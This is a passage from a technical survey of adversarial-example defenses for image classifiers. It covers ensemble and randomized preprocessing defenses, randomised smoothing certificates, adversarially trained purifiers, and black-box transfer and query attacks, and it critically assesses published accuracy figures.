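| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| The new attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, AggMo reached 23% without the new loss, and the new loss and shortcut method reached 51% without running averages, so the attack needed both. AutoAttack did worst, partly because it stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it once, and a random defense may well classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

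All three attackers had full access to the defense and correct gradients. They differed only in how well they used them, but that changed accuracy on Imagenette by 79 points, so readers learn very little here from knowing that an evaluation was "white-box".

The defense did better on CIFAR-10, where the new attack lowered accuracy by only 4 points more than PGD with EOT. This suggests that 29.9% is fairly close to the defense's true accuracy under attack, although a better attack could still lower it. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%. But the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.3% in the same comparison, with about the same clean accuracy, and it needs only one run per image.

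Later work also casts doubt on BaRT. Liu and colleagues tested 33 simple transformations as detectors, both singly and in combination. Against PGD examples for Inception-v3, 9% of the combinations detected nothing and 32% detected fewer than half the attacks. Some of these failing combinations used five or more transformations. Longer combinations usually did better, but many short ones beat longer ones, and adding a fourth transformation to a good set of three helped very little. Liu and colleagues recommend three well-chosen transformations over five random ones. They selected transformations using attacks that did not account for them, so their selection is a guide only against attackers unaware of the defense.

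*DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT's accuracy fell close to zero with four classifiers under adaptive PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. DRIFT, also a transformation-based defense, kept 60.2% and 58.7% accuracy under those two attacks with one of the classifiers. The paper's attacks ran for 40 steps and used BPDA and EOT, as BaRT's original evaluation did. The attack of Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. DRIFT therefore needs to be tested with a longer attack that uses exact gradients wherever they exist.

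### Ensemble everything everywhere

The newest of the three cases relies less on the number of transformations and more on how the system combines its answers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a three-part defense inspired by how the human eye makes tiny movements and sees an object at many levels of detail.

The first is the input, a stack containing the original 32-pixel CIFAR image and copies of it shrunk to 16, 8 and 4 pixels and scaled back up. The system adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. One network then classifies the whole stack.

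The second part takes votes from the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each one. When they perturbed images to fool the final layer, the classifiers on most inner layers still predicted the right class. When they attacked an early, middle or late layer, the damage stayed mostly within that part of the network. They describe the layers' weaknesses as only partly correlated and treat this as a defense in its own right.

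This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perturbation aimed at one layer isn't designed to fool the others, just as one made for an undefended classifier isn't designed to survive JPEG compression. The relevant test is whether a perturbation aimed at all the layers together can fool most of them.

The third part, CrossMax, turns the votes into one decision. Let z_{n,c} be the score that classifier n gives to class c. CrossMax works as follows:

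1. From each classifier's scores, subtract that classifier's highest score.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any classifier gave to that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the classifiers, or the second- or third-highest value when the classifiers differ in quality. The class with the highest result wins.

In an invented example, an attacker has fooled one of three classifiers very thoroughly.

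| | Score for dog | Score for car | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Car after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2 | 12 | −10 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Classifier C | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

A plain average of the scores would give "car", because classifier A's 12 outweighs the others. CrossMax gives "dog", and an attacker can no longer change the result by pushing a single classifier's scores to an extreme.

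On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the multi-resolution input alone kept 41.4% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack designed for randomized defenses. Adding the inner-layer votes raised this to 53.1%, and combining three such systems raised it to 71.9%, with 90.2% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the three-system combination kept 48.2%, about 5 points more than the best model on the public leaderboard. None of the multi-resolution models had adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images.

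### How CrossMax masks gradients

In the same example, CrossMax gives "dog" a lead of 0 − (−2) = 2 over "car", all of which comes from classifier C (5 − 3). A small change to the scores of A or B doesn't affect this lead, so PGD receives a gradient only from C, whereas a plain average would give it information about all three classifiers. After a few steps, another classifier may supply the median, and the gradient then changes direction abruptly.

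Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended something like this. They describe a cat-and-mouse game in which the classifier that matters keeps changing as the attacker alters the input. The gradient changes with it, which makes a successful perturbation harder to find but does not remove any that fools most of the classifiers at once.

They tried to rule out gradient masking by removing parts of CrossMax and repeating the attack on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. The full method kept 57.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 39.1% with an average in place of the second-highest value, and 40.6% with a plain average and neither subtraction. They argued that if the last step had been masking gradients, removing it would have reduced accuracy much more.

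That argument has two weaknesses. Adversarial training gives a model some real robustness, so accuracy would not fall to zero even if CrossMax contributed nothing. The random noise was also still in place and could still mislead the attack. A 19-point drop is therefore consistent with masking. A more informative test would have computed perturbations on the version with a plain average and then applied them to the version with CrossMax. If they lowered accuracy more than direct attacks did, that would show the direct attacks had missed perturbations that work.

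Zhang and colleagues' loss plots had pointed to randomness as the main source of roughness, and they identified CrossMax as the part of the ensemble that masked gradients. The version they tested had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. When they used standard techniques to adapt the attack to the defense's randomness and voting rule, accuracy fell to 10.9% at the same budget. The original attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images.

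### The budget error

The 10.9% comes from a corrected evaluation. The first version, published in November 2024 as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, put the defense's accuracy close to zero. Stanislav Fort could not reproduce this result with separate code that tracked the size of every perturbation. He traced the discrepancy to a loop around the attack in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

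This is the bug mentioned earlier, in which the attack measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output. Each round was limited to 8/255, but the attack ran for up to 20 rounds. When Fort reran the code, the total perturbation was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn every image plain grey. Fort reproduces an attacked image with a perturbation of 83/255, and it is visibly covered in noise.

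Fort found the error shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed it by email on December 10, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

Fort had a further objection. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a small demonstration model from a public notebook, and Fort thought a stronger version deserved the test. Using votes from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and an attack that stayed within 8/255, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. (Fort also argues that some of the successful perturbations change what people see, which would make them less clearly errors.)

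The 20% is better than nearly zero and is a fair correction, but it is less than half of the 46.3% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan originally reported for a ResNet-152 with inner-layer votes on the same dataset. The defense's own designer, using a properly limited attack, confirmed most of the criticism. The 20% cannot be compared directly with the 10.9%, which comes from a different model and an easier dataset, and a better attack could lower either figure.

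### What combining cost the attacker

All these defenses rely on roughly the same argument, that each part has weaknesses but no single small perturbation can exploit all of them at once. The evidence for this came from attacks that never properly searched for such a perturbation. Feature squeezing was tested against static attackers, BaRT against an attack with poor gradients, and the inner layers of the multi-resolution ensemble against perturbations aimed at one layer at a time. Later attackers didn't need a fundamentally new kind of attack. In each case, they wrote a single objective covering the whole system and made sure its gradient was usable.

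Combining defenses did make attacks harder in some cases. The clearest example is the tuned set of random transformations on CIFAR-10, which still had 29.9% accuracy after the best available attack. The joined detectors also increased the distortion an attacker needed by 60%, but the original distortion was so small that the perturbations remained invisible.

Computation rose much more. PGD usually needs about ten steps to approach its best result on an ordinary network. The attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 steps, and with ten draws per step that is over 10,000 gradient computations per image. NVIDIA cited this in support of BaRT, reporting that its attacks had taken almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server built for machine learning. But that total covered all the experiments, and getting one image past a classifier takes far less computation. The amount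 matters more to an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial examples, or to a defender who wants to train on them.

Combined defenses also have drawbacks for the defender, even when no one is attacking. BaRT took a few hundred milliseconds per image and lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 11 points. To justify such drawbacks, a combination has to outperform its best component against an equally good attack. He and colleagues made that comparison directly, and the largest gain they found was on MNIST, where fooling the combination took 23% more distortion.

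## Preprocessing with a proof or adversarial training

Failed attacks alone cannot prove that a defense is robust. Randomised smoothing instead provides a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, even if the attacker knows the whole defense. Another approach is to train the preprocessing step on attacks against the complete pipeline. This gives no proof, but it has measurably improved robustness against white-box attackers.

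### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise ξ:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c )

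Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. Then g returns the same class for every image less than R away from x in ℓ2 distance, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ in the earlier worked example, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the value with 90% of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the *certified radius* R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

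The proof considers what a perturbation δ can do to the vote. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot treat them completely differently. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The shift then moves the cloud ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, and the top class keeps a probability of at least

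Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above 50% as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the top class from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.6 to 53%.

The proof assumes nothing about f or how the attacker searches, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result. The radius is also the largest provable from p and σ alone, because for any longer perturbation there is some f with the same p whose vote would change.

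Adding noise does not by itself make a classifier robust. Cohen and colleagues prove that if f is a linear classifier with two classes, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. In Gao and colleagues' worked example, a majority vote over noisy inputs likewise gave back the undefended classifier. To get a large radius, the designer needs a classifier that stays accurate under heavy noise.

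### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. With 10,000 copies, the network would have to predict the class for about 9,090 of them to establish that p is at least 0.9.

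The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n), which gives the following limits for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius anyone can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, using an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Labelling an image without calculating its radius takes much less work. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

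If the vote is too close, the system declines to answer. At σ = 0.25, this happened on 12% of clean ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The proof rules out a changed label, but a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie, so an attacker may still be able to stop the system from answering.

The 99.9% confidence also requires the noise to be independent of the image. An attacker who knew the random seed could design a perturbation for those draws, as Liu and colleagues did with diffusion purifiers. The ideal classifier g would still be robust, but the vote over a limited number of copies might not be. A deployed system therefore needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

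### Adding a denoiser

Smoothing typically adds noise with σ between 0.25 and 1, or 64 to 255 colour levels, compared with only about 43 levels for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with as much noise as smoothing adds, so the early smoothed classifiers needed special training. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, a method they called *denoised smoothing*. The proof holds for any f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together.

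Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published diffusion model as the denoiser. The result is a combined defense made of noise, a denoiser, a classifier and a vote:

1. Find the diffusion model's noise level t that matches σ, which is where (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². Here σ is on the diffusion model's own colour scale.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t to get x_t.
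3. Run the network once to predict the noise n, and estimate the clean image as

   x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · n ) / √α_t

4. Classify x̂.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes and calculate R.

DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after just one. The usual multi-step process adds new noise at every step, which destroys information about the original image. The model may then invent details that belong to another class. A deterministic multi-step method did better than one step. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion network 35 times per copy.

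*Certified accuracy* at a radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Carlini and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| σ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
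| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier result at a radius of 0.5 was 57%. At 3.0, specially trained smoothed classifiers had reached 23.4%, well above the 13.1% here. The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the limit, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies.

Papers usually report the best result for each radius, in this case 71.1% at 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. But those figures come from different values of σ, and a real system can use only one. More noise also greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier scored 88.6% on them without the defense and almost 29 points less with σ = 1.

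On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 65.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, no attack within the 0.5 budget can lower its accuracy below 65.5%. Lee and Kim measured 79% for DiffPure at the same budget, but a stronger attack could lower that figure.

### Certified results since 2022

Two methods from 2025 improved on these results in different ways. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what happens when the diffusion model predicts the noise wrongly. If the true noise is ε′ and the network predicts n, the denoised image is

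x̂ = x + σ · (ε′ − n)

so prediction errors matter more when σ is large. They used a gradient step to find noise that made the classifier do worse after denoising, and then trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 62% with an ordinary classifier, 68% after training on random noise and 74% after training on the harder noise.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to both denoise and classify. A smaller version of their model took 6 seconds to certify an ImageNet image using 10,000 copies. The method of Carlini and colleagues took almost 4 minutes on the same hardware, and DensePure, which denoises each copy several times and takes an extra vote, took 52 minutes.

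| Method | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 2.0 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 3-point lead at a radius of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The improvements at larger radii are more convincing, particularly on CIFAR-10, where they tested 500 images.

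The basic proof requires the same noise level σ for every image, since an attacker might otherwise change σ by changing the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) relaxes this requirement and reports good results at both small and large radii with modest extra computation.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the proof to a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input to guide several denoising steps. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a random process reveals about its input. Each step uses a noisy copy of the image, and the squares of the amounts revealed add up. Four copies with σ = 1 therefore reveal as much as one copy with σ = 0.5, and give the same guarantee. Few sequences of preprocessing steps have a proof that covers the whole sequence, as this one does.

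### How small the certified changes are

The main objection to these certificates is that they cover only small changes. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, nearly three times the radius of 0.64 in the example. That radius covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 with σ = 0.5 would require a top-class probability of at least 99.975%.

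The mismatch is worse on ImageNet, where an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A budget of 4/255 per value allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about a third of a colour level.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information and the noise averages out. This is true, but at σ = 1 the ImageNet classifier in the earlier table had only 60% clean accuracy. A fairer defense of the method is that R is a minimum, so a perturbation longer than R may also fail, although the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

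*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates for another distance, ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. Its method is also nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. An ℓ1 radius of 3.0 is still small, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 distance of 96.

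The method is fast because it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image. The original proof needs no such approximation. If the real network behaves differently from the approximation, the certified radius could be too large. The unusually slow decline from 84.3% to 76.1% is a reason to check this with direct attacks.

### Training the preprocessor on attacks

Adversarial training normally changes the classifier, but it can instead change the preprocessor and leave the classifier as it is. The designer attacks the two together, then adjusts the preprocessor so that the classifier classifies the attacked images correctly.

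*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* reports that a denoiser can make a robust classifier much easier to attack. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 43.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by itself, but only 7.9% behind the type of denoiser that Liao and colleagues designed. That denoiser had been trained on perturbations made for the classifier alone, so it had never been trained to resist attacks on itself. In one comparison, preprocessing also more than doubled the distance between attacked images and the originals.

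Their method, JATP, trains the preprocessor on perturbations that attack the whole pipeline. The training attack is designed to change the features inside the classifier as much as possible, and the preprocessor learns to limit classification errors, changes in those features, and the pixel distance from the clean image. With JATP, the same classifier kept 41.7% accuracy under PGD, which was far better than with the other denoisers but slightly worse than with no preprocessor.

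Diffusion purifiers have gained more from this kind of training. Liu and colleagues, who had tested purifiers with known random draws, also developed a training method called ADDT. It alternates between two steps:

1. Add noise and a perturbation to a clean image, denoise it in one step, and adjust the perturbation to make a fixed classifier do worse.
2. Train the diffusion model to recover the clean image from the noisy, perturbed one.

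Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, which adversarial perturbations do not resemble. ADDT therefore draws a random Gaussian number for each colour value and rearranges the numbers to match the perturbation's order, so the largest number goes where the perturbation was largest. The result keeps some of the perturbation's pattern but has a Gaussian distribution.

On CIFAR-10, ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 random draws per step. (Kassis and colleagues seem to have quoted this 62.1% as DiffPure's accuracy, in which case they were comparing their result with an improved version of DiffPure.) With 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.8%. In a test with a smaller diffusion model, extra training on clean images gave no improvement, so the adversarial perturbations were probably responsible for the gain. On ImageNet,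 ADDT raised accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8% at 4/255, a difference of about five images out of 1,024.

*ADBM* changes what the diffusion model learns to predict. DiffPure's model learned to remove Gaussian noise from clean images, but a purifier receives a noisy copy of an attacked image:

x_t = √α_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − α_t) · ε′

At the noise level where purification starts, ADBM trains the network to predict

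ε′ + √( α_t / (1 − α_t) ) · δ

instead of ε′ alone. Subtracting this prediction, multiplied by √(1 − α_t), leaves √α_t · x, so a perfect prediction would remove the perturbation along with the noise. At lower noise levels, the share of δ shrinks towards zero.

To generate δ, the designers run three steps of PGD through the purifier and a fixed classifier. They keep the random noise and the noise level the same during each training step, so the attack doesn't need EOT. Training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original diffusion model needed.

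With five denoising steps, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Clean accuracy was similar, at 91.9% for ADBM and 92.5% for DiffPure. The attack used gradients through the full purifier, with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. In a separate test on DiffPure, doubling the steps or the draws did not make the attack stronger, which suggests it had converged.

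The ADBM paper also proves that purification becomes perfect as the training loss approaches zero. This guarantee is much weaker than a certified radius. The loss can't reach zero in practice because different clean images can produce the same noisy image, and the theorem gives no minimum accuracy against a new attack.

| Trained preprocessor | Comparison | Robust accuracy of the comparison | Robust accuracy with the trained preprocessor |
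|---|---|---|---|
| JATP | The same classifier with no preprocessor | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| ADDT | DiffPure | 48.9% | 55.8% |
| ADBM | DiffPure with five denoising steps | 42.2% | 47.7% |

All these figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADDT and ADBM used different classifiers and diffusion models, so their gains over DiffPure are more comparable than their final scores.

### Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

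Adversarially training the classifier still works much better than purifying its inputs against the kind of attack used in training. The strongest adversarially trained classifier in ADBM's comparison, a 2023 model, had 93.3% clean accuracy and kept 70.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 23 points more than ADBM. But it needed a lot of training data, including about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. The gap may be wider now if newer classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard have improved on it.

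The order reverses for other kinds of perturbation. The table shows results from *ADBM* for defenses trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and for DiffPure, which was not trained on any attacks.

| Defense | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier (2023) | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

This is an advantage for purification, because a defender can't choose which perturbations an attacker will use. But DiffPure already had most of this advantage, so it comes mainly from the diffusion process and only partly from ADBM's training. The comparison also leaves out classifiers trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, which would probably do much better in the last two columns.

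Adversarially trained classifiers are also easier to test, because they normally give the same answer every time and need only one run per image. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to run their strongest attack on 1,024 ImageNet images.

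## Attackers without access to the model

Companies that run a model on their own servers usually keep its weights private, so outsiders can't run PGD through the whole system. Instead, they can compute a perturbation on a model of their own and hope it also fools the target, or they can send the target many slightly different images and use its answers to guide a search.

### Attacks through a substitute model

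A transfer attack works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the *pure* version, the attacker trains a substitute on the ordinary labelled dataset and learns nothing about the defense. In the *adaptive* version, the attacker discards the original labels and uses the target's answers:

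1. Submit the training images to the defended system and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on those labels.
3. Add a slightly altered copy of each image, changed in the direction that most affects the substitute's score.
4. Label the new images in the same way and repeat.

With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and four rounds of training, the set grows to 400,000 images, so this attack also needs a lot of queries.

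Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and measured how many points of accuracy each added under the same attack. On each dataset, seven of the nine added less than 25 points. A form of JPEG compression designed for neural networks added 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training data, and roughly nothing against attackers with less.

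Against the attackers with less data, BaRT with ten transformations usually did worse than no defense. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 48%, more than 40 points below the undefended network's. A weak attack leaves the undefended network fairly accurate, so such a large loss of clean accuracy outweighs any protection BaRT provides.

The best result came from Buffer Zones, which applies a different secret transformation in front of each of several classifiers and answers only if they all agree. One version added 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Refusing to answer helps the defender here because a refused image counts as a failed attack and also gives the attacker no label to train on. The other success on CIFAR-10 was the statistical detection defense from the earlier table of attacks without averaging. It added as much as 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 but an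 average of only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, and white-box attackers had already defeated it.

Later work supports the main conclusions. Adding more transformations to BaRT eventually stopped helping, and Liu and colleagues found much the same thing when they used transformations as detectors. Mahmood and colleagues argued that black-box tests should adapt to the defense. Wang and colleagues showed how much this matters with transfer attacks that went through a substitute purifier.

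Their decision to leave out attacks that search with queries has held up less well. They made it because even a little randomness seemed enough to stop such attacks. But five of the nine defenses apply no random transformation to the input, and an attacker can overcome some randomness by sending more queries.

### Searching with queries

Many query attacks use the class scores that a system returns. Let m(x) be the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds once m(x) falls below zero.

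Square Attack changes the colours inside a randomly placed square and keeps the change if m falls. SPSA estimates a gradient instead. It picks a random direction u, queries two nearby images and calculates

( m(x + μu) − m(x − μu) ) / (2μ) · u

where μ sets the size of the step. The average over many directions approximates the gradient, which the attacker can then follow as in PGD. Other attacks need only the predicted label and search for the point where it changes.

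The attacker searches the whole defended system this way and needs no derivative of any step, so a fixed preprocessing step gives little protection. In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After 2,500 queries, an undefended network kept 0.9% accuracy, the same network behind a smoothing filter kept 0%, and DISCO, the neural-network cleaner mentioned earlier, kept 2.1%. After 200 queries, the filtered network kept 5.7% and the undefended network 26.6%. The filter had lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points, and it probably left many other images closer to being misclassified.

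### Why a little noise disturbs the search

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every query. Let ν be the standard deviation of this noise for each colour value, and suppose the attacker tries a random step with standard deviation μ. If G is the length of the gradient of m, the typical sizes are

change in m from the step: μ · G

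noise in the difference between two readings: √2 · ν · G

G cancels when the attacker compares the two, so only the ratio ν/μ matters. If both quantities follow bell curves, the measured change has the wrong sign with probability

(1/π) · arctan( √2 · ν/μ )

The attacker then keeps a bad step or rejects a good one. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent relationship for noise added inside the network. The attacker can average M readings of each image, which divides the noise by √M.

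| Defender's noise ÷ attacker's step | Wrong decisions, one reading | Ten readings | Fifty readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 25% |

Most wrong decisions are about steps that hardly change the score. The search makes about 58% of its normal progress per step at a ratio of 1, but only 14% at a ratio of 5.

In the earlier linear example with 3,072 colour values, a random step of one colour level changes the score by about 0.22. Noise of five levels adds about 1.5 to the difference between two readings, so the attacker can do little better than guess. The noise changes few labels, because it moves a single image's score by only about 1.1, while scores vary by 16 from image to image. A white-box attacker can still shift the score by 96, so the noise is far too weak to cancel a good perturbation, but it can make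 one hard to find without access to the model.

Noise may also make Square Attack reject many real improvements after one unusually low reading, because the attack compares each new reading with the lowest one so far.

### The price of averaging

Instead of averaging out the noise, an attacker can use larger steps to estimate gradients. Qin and colleagues found that noise with ν = 0.01 gave almost no protection against an attack with step size μ = 0.01. But larger steps make the estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to between 23% and 26%.

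Averaging avoids this problem, but cutting the noise by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many readings. Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the number of queries the attacker needs, which grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². When ν/μ is 5, the bound is about 65 times as high as it is without noise. An upper bound does not prove that a cleverer search would need that many queries.

Some defenses add noise to the output scores instead of to the image. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports that this reduced the success of one query attack to 0%. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that attack success hardly changed even when the attacker repeated each query 1,000 times.

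The attacks' very small steps may explain such results. The attack that Park, Khan and colleagues stopped changed one colour value by 0.0001 in each direction, about a fortieth of a colour level. If the score changes at the same rate as the pixel, the true difference between the two score readings is 0.0002. Output noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.014 to that difference, and averaging 1,000 readings still leaves more noise than signal. With a step of 0.01, the true difference would exceed the noise in a single pair of readings.

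In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) tested input noise, random cropping and resizing, and random rotations of up to 10 degrees against a much more persistent attacker. They ran Square Attack for 10,000 steps and averaged 10 or 50 readings at each step, or 100,000 or 500,000 readings per image. The perturbation budget was 12.75/255, and all the classifiers had adversarial training.

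| Classifier | Readings per step | No randomness | Noise | Crop and resize | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

Randomness clearly helped, and it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 points. Ali and colleagues conclude that noise is vulnerable to an attacker who averages 50 readings, but that cropping and rotation are not. On CIFAR-10, however, each of the three improved accuracy by about 21 or 22 points with 10 readings and by only 10 to 15 with 50. The classifiers differed, so averaging may not explain the whole drop, but these results don't establish that cropping or rotation is immune to averaging.

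The defender in these tests also combined 10 or 50 random draws into each answer. With one draw per answer, the ResNet-18 kept 37.4% accuracy with noise and 39.0% with rotation, slightly above the 36.1% it kept without any randomness, but only 26.4% with cropping. The attack checks for an error after every step, so it gets thousands of retries against a single-draw system.

However, combining draws can help the attacker if the system returns averaged scores. Each query then averages several readings, so 100,000 readings might take only 10,000 queries. Returning only the winning label would reveal less.

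### PuriDefense

PuriDefense divides the image into patches and sends each one to a purifier chosen at random from a pool of small purifiers. The purifier encodes the patch as a set of features, and a decoder then rebuilds each pixel's colour from the features around it. The designers trained 12 purifiers for each dataset, varying the network design and the attack that generated the training images.

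Each patch goes through only one purifier, so enlarging the pool doesn't slow the defense. In a test with one to ten purifiers, its running time stayed roughly constant, while a DISCO ensemble's running time grew almost in proportion to the number of purifiers. Simplifying DISCO's design also made each purifier about four times as fast.

The table shows accuracy under Square Attack after 200 and 2,500 queries, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

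| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 200 / 2,500 queries | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 200 / 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
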